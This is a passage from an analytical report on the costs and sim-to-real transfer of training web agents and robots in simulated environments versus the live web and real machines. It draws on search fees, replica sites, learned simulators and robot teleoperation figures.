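At SerpAPI's price, real search costs 8 to 33 times as much as simulation. At Serper's price, the largest simulator costs slightly more than real search, and the other two save less than $50. The simulation figures omit the cost of training the simulators, for which Sun and colleagues first had to collect examples from a real search engine. However, the simulators' GPUs are often idle during a run, so several training runs could share them. Search fees would also be ten times as high if an agent made ten searches per rollout, while a simulator could handle some of the extra queries in its idle time.

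Zhou and colleagues estimated the minimum search fees for training three published research agents: $360 for ASearcher, $2,918 for WebExplorer and $4,300 for DeepDive. They assumed 3.5 searches per task for ASearcher and 15 for the other two. The estimates cover only the main training run, so earlier experiments would add to the fees.

The searches in their own live trial cost about $350 for 50 training steps, which they describe as expensive. Each step also occupied 64 GPUs for 20 to 30 minutes, or roughly 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours in total. They used H20s rather than A100s, but at the A100 rate this would cost about $1,600 to $2,400, several times the search bill. Slow searches account for some of that GPU time.

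Zhou and colleagues avoided live reinforcement learning by training their final agent on stored examples, and they list its search cost as zero. But other models produced those examples on the real internet. The collection contains 33,000 successful attempts, and the generated questions took about 11 tool calls each to answer. That suggests around 370,000 calls, similar to the number of searches in the live trial, although some of the calls were for other tools. Anyone can reuse the stored examples without paying for the searches again.

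### Blocked and broken attempts

Bai and colleagues found that sites blocked their agent more often as training went on, because some sites reject frequent requests from the same server. Their system used GPT-4o to recognise blocked pages and stopped sending the agent to those sites. They also instructed the agent to leave any site that showed a CAPTCHA. Avoiding these sites saves computing time but gives the agent less practice on well-protected sites, which can include very important ones such as Amazon. Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

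Blocked attempts can also train the agent to avoid correct actions. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in five attempts at a task, but the website blocks one attempt before it finishes. The scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The advantage formula gives each successful attempt +0.5 and the blocked one −2. Training then discourages the blocked attempt's actions four times as strongly as it encourages those of any successful attempt. Without the block, all five attempts would have scored 1 and the developer would have discarded the group.

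Researchers can limit this damage. Kar and colleagues' judge can label an attempt a "website failure" if it hits a timeout, server error or CAPTCHA, and the system discards that attempt. But the judge has to distinguish the site's failures from the agent's, and screenshots don't always make the difference clear. Bai and colleagues trained only on successful attempts, so a blocked attempt wasted computing time but didn't penalise the agent.

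Redesigning a live site causes similar trouble because clicks that used to be correct become misleading examples, as Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* points out. The correct answer to a task can also change, so the developer has to keep checking old tasks. Copied sites also crash, time out and fail to reset properly, which the lab treats as a serious problem, but a developer can repair a copy.

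The cost of lost attempts depends on how expensive the model is to run. If an attempt costs m and a share f of live attempts is lost, each usable live attempt costs

m / (1 − f).

Suppose 20% of attempts on the live site are lost. For a small model at one cent per attempt, this adds a quarter of a cent to the cost of each usable attempt, so a $20,000 replica would pay for itself after eight million usable attempts. At Erdil and colleagues' $7.50 per attempt, it adds about $1.88, and the replica would pay for itself after about 10,700. This assumes that lost attempts cost as much as completed ones, which overstates the loss if the site blocks the agent on the first page.

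It also assumes a k of 1, meaning practice on the replica is as useful as live practice. If simulated and live attempts have the same compute cost, the replica saves money only when k is below 1/(1 − f), or 1.25 in this example. For an expensive model, whether k is below this limit matters much more than the price of the replica.

### Which costs matter to a large laboratory

Nearly all of these costs would matter to a university group. A $20,000 replica could use up a small project's budget, and a few thousand dollars for searches or judging could limit how many experiments the group can run. Recorded sites, free shared copies and read-only practice on the live web suit it better than commercial replicas.

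The fees would hardly matter to a large laboratory. Zhou and colleagues' highest estimate of search costs, $4,300, is less than Erdil and colleagues expect a laboratory to spend on computing for two tasks. Lost attempts matter more, because each one may waste several dollars of computing time.

Large-scale training would probably also attract more blocking. Five training runs, each with 64 attempts at each of 200 tasks, would make 64,000 attempts on a single site. In *WebGym*, 20 websites account for about half the tasks, so 24,000 randomly chosen attempts would average about 600 on each of those websites. Sites were already blocking the agent at that level of traffic. A laboratory can try to negotiate access, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe, but a laboratory can't buy access to a site if the owner refuses.

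Accidents are another reason to use copied sites. Amazon AGI Lab warns that a half-trained agent on the open web might delete data or buy a $5,000 item. That purchase would cost as much as the GPU time for about 500,000 rollouts at one cent each.

Building copied sites takes skilled people's time, which large laboratories find scarce. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and that managing experts was harder than finding them. Training on live sites removes the work of building the copy, but somebody still has to write good tasks and check the graders.

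The strongest financial argument for the live web is its variety of sites. *WebGym*'s training tasks cover 127,645 websites, and replicating them all at $20,000 each would cost about $2.6 billion. Recorded and generated sites can provide much of that variety for far less money. A laboratory would need the live web for variety only if agents trained on these cheaper sites did noticeably worse on real ones.

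## Do web agents trained in simulation perform as well on the real web?

Agents trained in simulation have so far searched and read the live web about as well as agents trained on it. There is much less evidence about payments, logins and tasks that involve other people. Nearly all the comparisons use small models, and in most of them the researchers were testing their own simulator.

A simulator saves money only if k, the number of simulated rollouts needed to improve an agent as much as one live rollout does, is low enough.

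### Replica sites and live sites

*WebHarbor* provides the closest comparison for browsing. It started with the same 4-billion-parameter model as Yang and colleagues and used the same training method, but trained on replicas instead of live websites. Yang and colleagues' agent practised 2,102 tasks on 704 real websites, while *WebHarbor*'s practised 2,288 tasks on 123 replicas. The table gives success rates in percent.

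| Test | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (15 live sites) | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (over 100 live sites) | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| WebArena (self-hosted sites) | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebHarbor's own test (replicas) | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |

The replica-trained agent leads on both live tests, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The live-trained agent's scores on those tests come from Yang and colleagues' own paper, published five months earlier, and the websites may have changed since. The scores also exclude invalid attempts, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA, so the two agents may have faced somewhat different sets of tasks.

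Familiarity with the sites could also have helped the agent, because the 123 replicas copy sites in Online-Mind2Web. However, the team kept all WebVoyager sites out of training, and the agent's lead was larger on that benchmark.

How the tests are graded may matter more. Language models grade the two live tests, while programs check the results in the other two rows. Practice on replicas added 21 and 23 points on the model-graded tests, but 2.7 and 0.9 points on the program-graded ones. When a model graded *WebHarbor*'s own test, the gain was 6 points instead of 0.9. A model also supplied the rewards during training, so the agent may have become better at satisfying a model judge than at finishing tasks. The program-graded tests also contain more tasks that change stored data, which may be harder to learn. In addition, a program can reject a valid solution that its writer didn't expect.

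The live-trained agent did much better than its starting model on live sites but worse on both program-graded tests, so live practice gave no general advantage. Five of the Microsoft researchers behind the agent also worked on *WebHarbor*, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the result.

### Stored documents and invented facts

Yan and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison for search, training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, such as which landmark a photo shows. During a single pass through the training questions, one copy searched a stored version of Wikipedia and the other searched Google. On five tests, the copy trained with Wikipedia averaged 48.8%, and the copy trained with Google averaged 1.88 points higher. Each kind of training was run only once, so a gap that small could be partly luck.

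Live search calls took 6,018 seconds and local ones 457, a difference of about 93 minutes. Live search was therefore about 13 times slower, though that ratio covers only the search calls, not the whole training run. The fees were also small. Eight attempts at each of 6,549 questions make about 52,000 attempts, so one search per attempt would cost about $26 at the quoted $0.50 per 1,000 calls.

The gap was small even though an encyclopedia lacks many of the answers on the live web, probably in part because of how the agent was rewarded. Yan and colleagues first had the model try each question eight times without tools, and marked the question as needing a search if every attempt failed. During training, the agent earned credit for searching on those questions and for answering the others directly, so it could learn when to search even if Wikipedia didn't have the answer.

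The agent's queries also worked with a search engine it hadn't trained on. With identical queries on 246 questions, 64.1% of answers were correct with Google's results and 56.1% with the local results. The experiment wasn't completely separate from the live web, though, because both copies used image-search results that the researchers had collected from Google beforehand.

In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) replaced the web with an invented world. They generated about 3,600 fictional people, places and organisations, wrote an encyclopedia-style page for each, and produced about 41,000 questions that require following links between them. To make sure an agent could find the links, they tried 15 search queries for each one and kept it only if at least five returned the right page.

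A 7-billion-parameter agent trained in simulation outscored ASearcher, an agent of the same size trained on the live web, on two difficult tests, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch. Both agents used live search, and a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. The simulation-trained agent scored 42.7% on GAIA and 49% on xbench-DeepSearch, against 38.8% and 32% for ASearcher. The GAIA test had only 103 questions here, so the difference on it was four questions.

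Zhang and colleagues estimate that the web-trained agent's search fees exceed $500 per run. They assume 30,000 questions, eight attempts at each and three searches per attempt, or 720,000 searches.

The two agents also trained on different questions and schedules, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of simulation. When Zhang and colleagues left out the harder, multi-part questions, their agent's GAIA score fell to 28.2%. When they kept those questions but mixed them in from the start, it scored 34.0%. Both scores are below ASearcher's, so their agent's advantage depended on including the harder questions and introducing them later.

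Comparing two versions of ASearcher, one trained on the live web and one on local documents, gives a better idea of what the live web contributes. The locally trained version scored 12.6 points lower on GAIA but 11 points higher on xbench, and it averaged 2 points higher on seven easier question sets, so training on the live web showed no consistent advantage.

### How a language model can imitate a website

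Unlike a replica or a document collection, a learned simulator has no website or database behind it. Language models work by continuing a text, so a developer can supply the record of a session up to the agent's latest action and have the model write the next page or tool output. In symbols, the next observation is

o′ = f(c, h, a),

where c contains the instructions and the starting state, h is the history of the session and a is the latest action. To train the simulator, the developer takes recorded sessions, hides one of the real environment's responses and adjusts the model to predict it.

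*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a simulator of this kind developed at Meta. Suppose the agent has to find a blue kettle for under $40 and put it in the basket. The simulator gives it a results page as a plain list of products and buttons, and the agent clicks on a $35 kettle.

The simulator now receives the task, the session so far, the click and a few similar steps from earlier sessions. It first reasons in writing that the click should open a product page, that the price should still be $35 and that the shop probably offers several colours. Then it writes the new page, with the kettle's name and price, a choice of black or blue, and an add-to-basket button. It also gives a reward of 0, because the task isn't finished. The agent reads this page and chooses its next action, perhaps selecting blue. If the agent had clicked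 a button that didn't exist, the simulator would have written an error page instead.

Without the written reasoning, the agent's success on a shopping test fell from 63.9% to 55.8%. The session history matters too, because no database stores the kettle's price. If the agent returns to the results page ten steps later, the simulator has to find the $35 in the history, or it may generate a different price.

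Errors of this kind build up over a rollout. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator to describe only what changes after each action, since most actions leave most of the page unchanged. Its descriptions of small changes matched the real changes 97% of the time. About 36% of actions loaded a substantially different page, and the simulator got about 12% of those pages completely wrong.

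Together, these figures imply that about 4% of steps produce a completely wrong page. If the errors are independent, about 20% of five-step rollouts contain at least one such page. The share rises to about 44% at 13 steps, the average length in Bai and colleagues' live speed test. Ding and colleagues got their best results from simulated rollouts of four to five steps. To cover longer tasks, they started many rollouts partway through a recorded session.

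### A search engine that withholds the answer

*Qwen-AgentWorld* compared training in a learned simulator with training on live search, using WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table of facts from the web. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of required entries it found. A 35-billion-parameter agent scored 34.0% before this training. Training in simulation raised its score to 50.3%, while training with a live search engine raised it to 45.6%.

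The two training runs may have differed in length. The Qwen team plots the first 60 steps of both and writes that simulation matched or slightly exceeded live search in the "overlapping range", which suggests that one run continued further, but the team doesn't give either run's length when describing the comparison. The 50.3% is also the simulated agent's score in the main results, so it may reflect extra training. The safer conclusion is that training in simulation kept up with training on live search over those 60 steps.

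The practice worlds were fictional, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. One described the smartphone market of 2029, with real brands but made-up phones. The agent couldn't answer from memory, so it had to search. Fiction also avoids the simulator's main weakness, which is reproducing real search results, because an invented world has no real results to match. When the Qwen team measured how faithfully models could reproduce real environments, the best score for search was 37.8 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for software engineering.

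The team also instructed the simulator to make its search snippets "tease information without fully answering", which led the two agents to behave differently. Both went from about five searches per attempt to 3.5. But the simulation-trained agent went from opening 2.5 full pages per attempt to 4, while the live-trained agent dropped to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information. The *SearchGym* agent also opened more pages than its web-trained counterpart, 0.9 per question compared with 0.07.

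Opening more pages probably helps on WideSearch, where missing entries lower the score, but it would waste time on simple questions. A developer could also shorten real snippets when training an agent on the live web. Until someone tries that, it's hard to tell how much of the benefit came from simulation and how much from harder training.

The Qwen team's experiments with other software tools suggest that the added difficulty mattered. Training in an ordinary simulation lowered the agent's score on one test from 32.4% to 31.5% and raised it on another from 21.5% to 24.6%. When the simulator also deliberately introduced problems, such as intermittent errors and incomplete results, the scores rose to 36.1% and 33.8%.

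The Qwen team says in its introduction that it uses simulation to provide kinds of practice that real environments can't, "Not for Cost Reduction." This is plausible given the size of the models. In the experiments with software tools, the simulator had 397 billion parameters, about 11 times as many as the agent, and it had to write every response. The cheaper real search services charge a dollar or less per 1,000 queries.

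### Where the simulator's knowledge comes from

With a learned simulator, much of the contact with real systems happens earlier, when the simulator's training data is collected. The Qwen team trained its simulator on at least ten million recorded interactions with terminals, browsers, Android devices, software tools and other environments. Some of these environments ran in containers, so not all the data came from live systems. But an agent or a person had to take each action before the simulator could learn its result.

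Such recordings can be useful even without a simulator. In another experiment, the Qwen team trained an agent only to predict how real environments had responded in recorded sessions. The agent took no actions during this training, but its WideSearch score rose from 33.4% to 46.2%. Live practice led to about the same score, from a slightly higher starting point.

Ding and colleagues trained an agent using a general-purpose model as the simulator, without first training that model on real sessions to learn how websites respond. On live sites, the agent succeeded 28.6% of the time, no better than the 28.9% it achieved before training. With a simulator trained on real sessions, it reached 35.4% in the same comparison and 38.7% in the paper's main results.

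Even with the trained simulator, agents that practised only in simulation tended to do worse than the supervised baseline, which had learned by copying successful sessions. Replacing about 40% of the simulated rollouts with recorded real ones raised performance well above that baseline, and adding more real data helped little. The main runs used half real and half simulated rollouts. The real rollouts came from an existing collection, so the agent did not act on live sites during this stage.

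The Qwen team's agents improved with simulated practice alone, so mixing in real practice isn't always necessary. But their simulator was trained on far more data, and their search agent practised in fictional worlds where factual errors mattered less.

Chen and colleagues needed much less data for a narrower simulator. With a simulator built from 10,000 recorded steps, or roughly 1,000 rollouts, they could train an agent to succeed more than half the time on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They also measured how much direct practice a simulator can replace. The table shows their results averaged across three models trained with the group-comparison method described earlier.

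| Test | 80,000 steps in the original environment | Learned simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 steps in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| WebArena (self-hosted websites) | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The three original environments, which Chen and colleagues call "real", are all simulations or self-hosted sites, so the table doesn't measure performance on the live web. The paper's text also gives a success rate above 30% on WebArena, but its results table shows 9% to 15% for agents trained with the simulator.

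In the first two rows, however, simulated practice followed by 5,000 steps in the original environment beat 80,000 steps there alone. If the same held on the live web, developers would still need live rollouts, but far fewer.

In the break-even formula, collecting the recordings is part of the fixed cost F. Developers can reuse public collections, as Ding and colleagues did, and many training runs can share one simulator. But recordings go out of date, as replicas do, and they contain only actions that somebody has already tried. A simulator trained mainly on sessions of searching and reading would have to predict what happens after a bank declines a card from few or no examples.

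### Logins, payments and other people

The live tests provide little evidence about actions with lasting effects. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all three agents in *WebHarbor*'s comparison, 128 only required finding information. GAIA, xbench, WideSearch, and Yan and colleagues' five tests also consist of questions to answer or facts to collect.

Good results on those tasks may not carry over. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared a full training method on checked synthetic websites with simpler training on unchecked ones. The full method scored 14.2 points higher on WebShop but only 6.2 points higher on WebArena-style tasks. The gains were largest where the test tasks resembled the training tasks.

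The best evidence on logins and transactions favours training on replicas. About a third of *WebHarbor*'s tasks require the agent to log in, which live training tasks rarely do. With automatic login switched off on WebArena, the replica-trained agent succeeded on 26.1% of tasks and the live-trained agent on 16.8%. With automatic login on, the replica-trained agent led by 21.4 points on WebArena tasks that involve a transaction. But WebArena is self-hosted, so these results show only that training on one set of copies carried over to another. A real shop may also send a security code to the buyer's phone or reject a suspicious payment.

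None of the comparisons tests whether an agent can deal with a seller who replies slowly or a colleague who misunderstands a message. People are hard to simulate, and a learned simulator may portray them as more patient and predictable than they are.

The Qwen team removed browser and phone recordings that contained CAPTCHAs or server errors, and *WebHarbor*'s live scores exclude blocked attempts. How an agent responds when a site blocks it matters for safety, but these results don't show whether agents trained in simulation learn to stop or to look for a way around the block.

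It's also unclear whether the findings apply to the strongest models. The agents in the live-web comparisons had between 4 and 35 billion parameters. The Qwen team trained a 397-billion-parameter agent in simulation, which raised its WideSearch score from 70.1% to 74.0%, but reported no matching run on the live web. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already completes 87% of *WebHarbor*'s test tasks when programs grade them and 95% when a model does, so it would have little left to learn from tasks of that difficulty.

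Researchers who build a simulator have a reason to publish when it beats live training and to keep working on it when it doesn't, so the favourable results are probably somewhat better than a typical developer should expect. Yan and colleagues reported a small deficit, and Ding and colleagues reported a failure with purely simulated practice. Both results are more convincing because they run against the researchers' interest.

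A developer could test the missing cases without training on the live web. For example, an agent trained on replica shops could place a hundred real orders for refundable goods, with a person approving each payment. That would measure the sim-to-real gap for purchases with far less activity on live sites than a training run of tens of thousands of rollouts would require.

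## What does robot practice cost in simulation and on real machines?

An hour of GPU time for simulated robot practice costs a dollar or two. An hour on a real robot with a human operator costs perhaps $14 in China, and more where wages are higher. But simulation first requires building a good enough copy of the room and its objects, and the skill learned there then has to work on a real robot. Walking usually carries over well, while handling objects does so much less reliably, although results have improved since 2025.

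Unlike the web agents described so far, many robots are trained by imitation, because trial and error is slow and risky with a real arm. A person performs the task by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation) while software records the camera images and motor positions. The robot's model then learns to produce similar movements from similar images. Each recorded performance is a demonstration, so k, the exchange rate between simulated and live practice, here means the number of simulated demonstrations worth one real one.

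### An hour on a real robot

The newsletter article *what a robot hour actually costs* gives figures from China for both the robot and its operator. It cites a stock-market filing by the manufacturer Leju, which sold 577 of its Kuavo humanoid robots in 2025 at an average of 308,100 yuan (about $44,000) each. It puts the pay of the people who collect the data at 21 to 26 yuan an hour.

Let P be the price of the robot, L the number of hours it lasts, w the operator's wage and m the hourly cost of repairs, supervision and floor space. An hour of collection then costs

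P/L + w + m.

If the robot lasts three years at 2,000 hours a year, P/L is about 51 yuan an hour, twice the operator's wage. If m is 25 yuan an hour, which is a guess, the total is about 100 yuan, or $14, an hour.

An hour of collection yields less than an hour of usable data, because the operator must reset the objects after each attempt, discard failures and take breaks. If usable recordings fill half the shift, a usable hour costs about $29. The newsletter reports that such data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, or roughly $70 to $140. Either the sellers' margins are large or the overheads are higher than this estimate assumes.

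Collection rates vary widely between laboratories. *Real2Render2Real* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.7 demonstrations a minute on simple tabletop tasks, or about 100 an hour. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recording 50 successful demonstrations on a humanoid took between one and 1.7 hours, not counting setup. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that recording 200 demonstrations of a robot arm opening a drawer took about two working days, or about 12 an hour. At $14 an hour, a demonstration would cost 14 cents at the fastest rate and $1.12 at the slowest.

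Reinforcement learning on a real robot doesn't need an operator for every movement, but somebody has to watch the robot. A half-trained robot moves clumsily, which wears out its joints and can damage its surroundings. Shi and colleagues name safety, resets and the number of attempts required as the usual constraints.

### An hour in simulation

Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, estimate that one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, generates 500 demonstrations of two-armed tasks in about three hours. That is roughly five times as fast as teleoperation. At the $1.48 an hour used earlier for an A100, the 500 demonstrations would cost $4.44, or just under a cent each. Teleoperation at $14 an hour would cost about 42 cents per demonstration. Simulation would be cheaper per demonstration even if k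 were 40.

Software can produce these demonstrations with little human help. A common method cuts a few dozen human demonstrations in the simulator into segments, such as reaching for a cup and lifting it. It then shifts the segments to fit new positions of the cup and joins them together. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 human demonstrations per kitchen task into 10,000.

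A humanoid that walks, squats and carries things is more expensive to simulate. Yang, Liu and colleagues used eight RTX 4090s, and only 25% to 34% of the generated attempts succeeded. On average, they still collected demonstrations 1.8 times as fast as they could by teleoperation. At the same prices as before, each successful simulated demonstration would cost 13 to 28 cents, against 29 to 47 cents for a real one. With labour this cheap, simulation loses its cost advantage once k exceeds two or three.

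The developer also has to build the scene. Yang, Liu and colleagues photographed a room with a smartphone, and an AI agent turned the images into a working model. The agent set the mass and friction of each object and checked, for example, that the cabinet door opened. This took seven hours and 13 minutes and cost $22.82 in AI subscriptions. More than half the time went to seven objects that the robot had to handle.

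Shi and colleagues spent about one working day on a simpler simulator, which they used for four tasks. They measured the table and robot, lined up the simulated camera by hand, and tuned the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed a recorded path to within about 2 cm. Their resource estimates for the drawer task allow a fairly complete comparison.

| Step | Time | Who or what does the work |
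|---|---|---|
| Build the simulator (shared by four tasks) | about 1 working day | engineer |
| Record 200 real demonstrations | about 2 working days | operator and robot |
| Generate simulated demonstrations | 1.5 hours | one RTX 4090 |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | 9.4 hours | two H100s |

The robot did better with 20 real demonstrations plus simulation than with 200 real demonstrations alone. Leaving out 180 demonstrations saves about 1.8 days of collection, worth about $200 at $14 an hour. Renting the H100s would cost $28 at the A100 rate or $112 at four times that rate, and a quarter of the engineer's day could use up the rest of the saving. The financial case for simulation is therefore weak where operators earn $3 an hour and strong where they earn $30. Apart from cost, the robot succeeds more often, and the computers can run overnight.

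### The grasping robots and the Rubik's Cube

In *QT-Opt* (2018), Google researchers trained seven robot arms to pick objects out of bins, almost entirely through practice on real machines. Over four months, the arms made about 580,000 attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours and learned to grasp unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. The task suits real-world practice because a dropped object falls back into the bin, so the robot can try again without anyone resetting the scene.

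OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube entirely in simulation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports about 13,000 years of simulated experience, produced over several months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. At an assumed two cents per core-hour, the processors alone would cost about $14,000 a day. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles 20% of the time.

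*Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (2019), a follow-up to the grasping project, combined simulated and real practice. Training only in simulation gave 70% success on unfamiliar objects, and adding 5,000 real grasps raised this to 91%. That was five percentage points below the original project's success rate, with less than 1% as many real grasps.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

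Small physical errors matter a lot when a robot grips something, because friction limits what it can hold. A surface can resist a sideways force of at most μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force pressing the surfaces together. A two-fingered gripper can therefore hold an object only if 2μN is at least the object's weight.

A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the friction coefficient μ is 0.5 in the simulator, each of the robot's two fingers has to press with 2.9 newtons to hold the cup, and the robot may learn to use 3.5 to be safe. If the real cup is more slippery, with a μ of 0.3, each finger needs 4.9 newtons, so the cup falls. The robot could learn to squeeze much harder, but then it would crush a paper cup.

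Walking leaves more room for error than gripping does. A foot that pushes sideways with a fifth of the force pressing it down won't slip on any floor where μ is above 0.2, whether the true value is 0.3 or 0.5. The robot also takes a new step every fraction of a second and can correct the previous one, but it can't undo dropping a glass. Developers can cover the remaining uncertainty by randomly varying friction, mass and other properties during training, which is called domain randomisation. One cautious gait may work across the whole range, but there may be no single grip that suits both ceramic and paper.

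Soft materials are harder still, because a cloth or plastic bag changes shape wherever the robot touches it, and each fold creates new points of contact. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Flying and walking robots, by contrast, learn well from simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues credit parallel simulation with producing four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human racing champions. But they also cite successes in assembly and other tasks that involve a lot of contact.

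Yang, Liu and colleagues saw the difference within a single task. After training on simulated demonstrations, their humanoid walked to a table in all 20 trials, picked up a banana in 15 and put it in a basket in 12. An existing controller handled balance, which made the walking easier.

Besides physics, the realism of the training images also mattered. In a smaller experiment with 100 demonstrations, the robot picked up the banana in 10 of 20 trials when trained on images from a photorealistic reconstruction, but in only three when trained on ordinary computer graphics. Walking hardly changed, with 20 successes using the photorealistic images and 18 using the ordinary graphics. A robot can approach a table using a crude image of it, but it has to see exactly where a banana is to pick it up.

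### How much real data can simulation replace?

Maddukuri and colleagues, mostly at the University of Texas at Austin and NVIDIA, tested co-training on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid. They recorded 50 real demonstrations for each arm task and 20 for each humanoid task. They then added demonstrations from simulated scenes with the same goals and kinds of objects, along with a large existing collection not made for these tasks. Average success on the real robots rose from 45.3% to 83.2%.

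One task, closing a cabinet door, inflates that average because its success rate rose from 10% to 100%. Without it, the average gain falls from 38 points to 27. That is still large, especially since the existing collection required no new scene-building and raised the six-task average to 76.8% without the custom scenes.

On a cup-moving task with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the robot did best, succeeding 95% of the time, when 99% of its training examples were drawn from simulation. With a higher share, success fell to as low as 60%, presumably because the robot saw too little of the real world. Rendering the simulated scenes from a different camera position reduced success to 70%. In a separate experiment, co-training still helped when the robot had 400 real demonstrations.

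Shi and colleagues went beyond imitation. They first trained models on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations, then let them practise by trial and error in the simulator. To stop this practice from spoiling the real-world skills, they minimised a combined loss,

L = L_RL + β·L_real,

where L_RL rewards success in simulation, L_real penalises departures from the real demonstrations, and β sets the balance. With a model called π0.5, average success over four tabletop tasks was 26.7% after training on real demonstrations alone, 45.9% after imitation of the mixture and 66.1% with the full method.

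On the drawer task, trial and error helped more than extra demonstrations did. The team also recorded a skilled simulated robot and trained the model to imitate the recordings, using about as much simulated data as the full method. This model succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 65% for the full method. But on a task that involved fitting a peg into a hole with about a millimetre of clearance on each side, the full method raised success only from 32.5% to 42.5%, which fits the argument about contact. Each result comes from one trained model, and the drawer scores are based on 20 trials.

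Yu and colleagues generated robot demonstrations without simulating the physics of contact. They scanned the objects with a phone, filmed one person doing the task, and rendered new videos in which the object follows a prescribed path as though attached to the gripper. One RTX 4090 produced 51 demonstrations a minute, about 27 times the speed of teleoperation.

Their results allow a rough estimate of k. Averaged over five tasks and two types of model, 1,000 rendered demonstrations gave 73% success and 150 teleoperated ones gave 67%, so k was at most about 6.7. With less data, k was lower. Training on 150 rendered demonstrations gave 27% success, about what one would expect from 60 teleoperated ones, so k was about 2.5. A developer who measures k in a small trial could therefore underestimate the simulated data needed for good performance.

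Even with 6.7 rendered demonstrations for every teleoperated one (k = 6.7), the method saves time. Rendering 1,000 demonstrations takes 20 minutes after ten minutes of setup, while teleoperating 150 takes nearly an hour and a half. But the software doesn't simulate forces, so it can't produce demonstrations that involve soft objects, pushing or sliding.

### When simulation alone did better

Yang, Liu and colleagues obtained the most favourable result for simulation. Their humanoid learned three tasks that combined walking with handling objects, such as carrying a basket and closing a cabinet door with its foot. People performed each task 15 times in the simulator, and software expanded these performances into 800 demonstrations. Training on these gave 66.7% success on the real robot, compared with 46.7% for 100 real demonstrations and 43.3% for 100 simulated ones. The similar success rates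 at 100 demonstrations suggest a k close to 1.

Adding the 100 real demonstrations to the 800 simulated ones reduced success to 53.3%. That is eight fewer successes in 60 trials than with simulation alone, which could be chance. But a small follow-up experiment suggests that the simulated movements were fine and that the robot had trouble learning from two sets of images that looked different. When the team replaced the simulated images with real photographs of the same movements, a mixed set of 50 demonstrations gave ten successes in ten trials, up from six.

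The table compares results within each study. The tasks differ too much to compare one row with another.

| Study and task | Real data only | Simulation only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, picking and placing | 71.9% | 6.3% | 81.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, placing a mug, model trained from scratch | 40.0% | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Yu and colleagues, placing a mug, pre-trained model | 73.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
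| Yang, Liu and colleagues, three humanoid tasks | 46.7% | 66.7% | 53.3% |

Simulation alone failed almost completely for Shi and colleagues, who didn't try to match the real scene's colours, textures or lighting. It worked well in the two studies that reconstructed real objects from photographs. A developer can therefore pay to make the simulated scene realistic or pay for real demonstrations afterwards. Realistic reconstruction is becoming cheap, at about $23 a room, but each one covers only one place.

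Choosing the simulated data carefully also helps. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each simulated demonstration would increase the probability of movements that had succeeded on the real robot. They kept useful demonstrations that weren't too similar to each other. On three real tasks, training on the selected demonstrations beat training on the full collection by 65, 35 and 80 percentage points. Some simulated data evidently does harm, so a mixture that performs badly may only need the harmful demonstrations removed.

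People can supply the realistic images without using a robot. Fang and colleagues filmed human hands doing the tasks, which was about five times as fast as teleoperating a robot, and combined the recordings with simulated robot movements. After training on this combination, a robot given eight real demonstrations of stacking bowls did about as well in unfamiliar scenes as one trained on 160 real demonstrations alone. Across four tasks with 80 real demonstrations each, the added training raised success in unfamiliar scenes from 8.8% to 62.5%.

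### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg argues that robots lack the data that made chatbots possible. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large models. Reading text alone for that long, at 250 words a minute without sleep, would cover about 13 trillion words. The largest robot dataset reported when Goldberg was writing, in August 2025, contained about one year of recordings, and catching up would take about 100,000 years if one year of data were added each year.

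In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data. Videos of people don't solve the problem either, because exact finger movements and forces are hard to recover from two-dimensional images.

The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours of practice as a chatbot needs of reading. Robot models often start from models already trained on internet text and images, so they don't need robot data to learn what a mug is. Data collection has also sped up. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist announced that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of real-world manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate the gap would close in about 1,700 years, or in eleven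 if the rate doubled every year.

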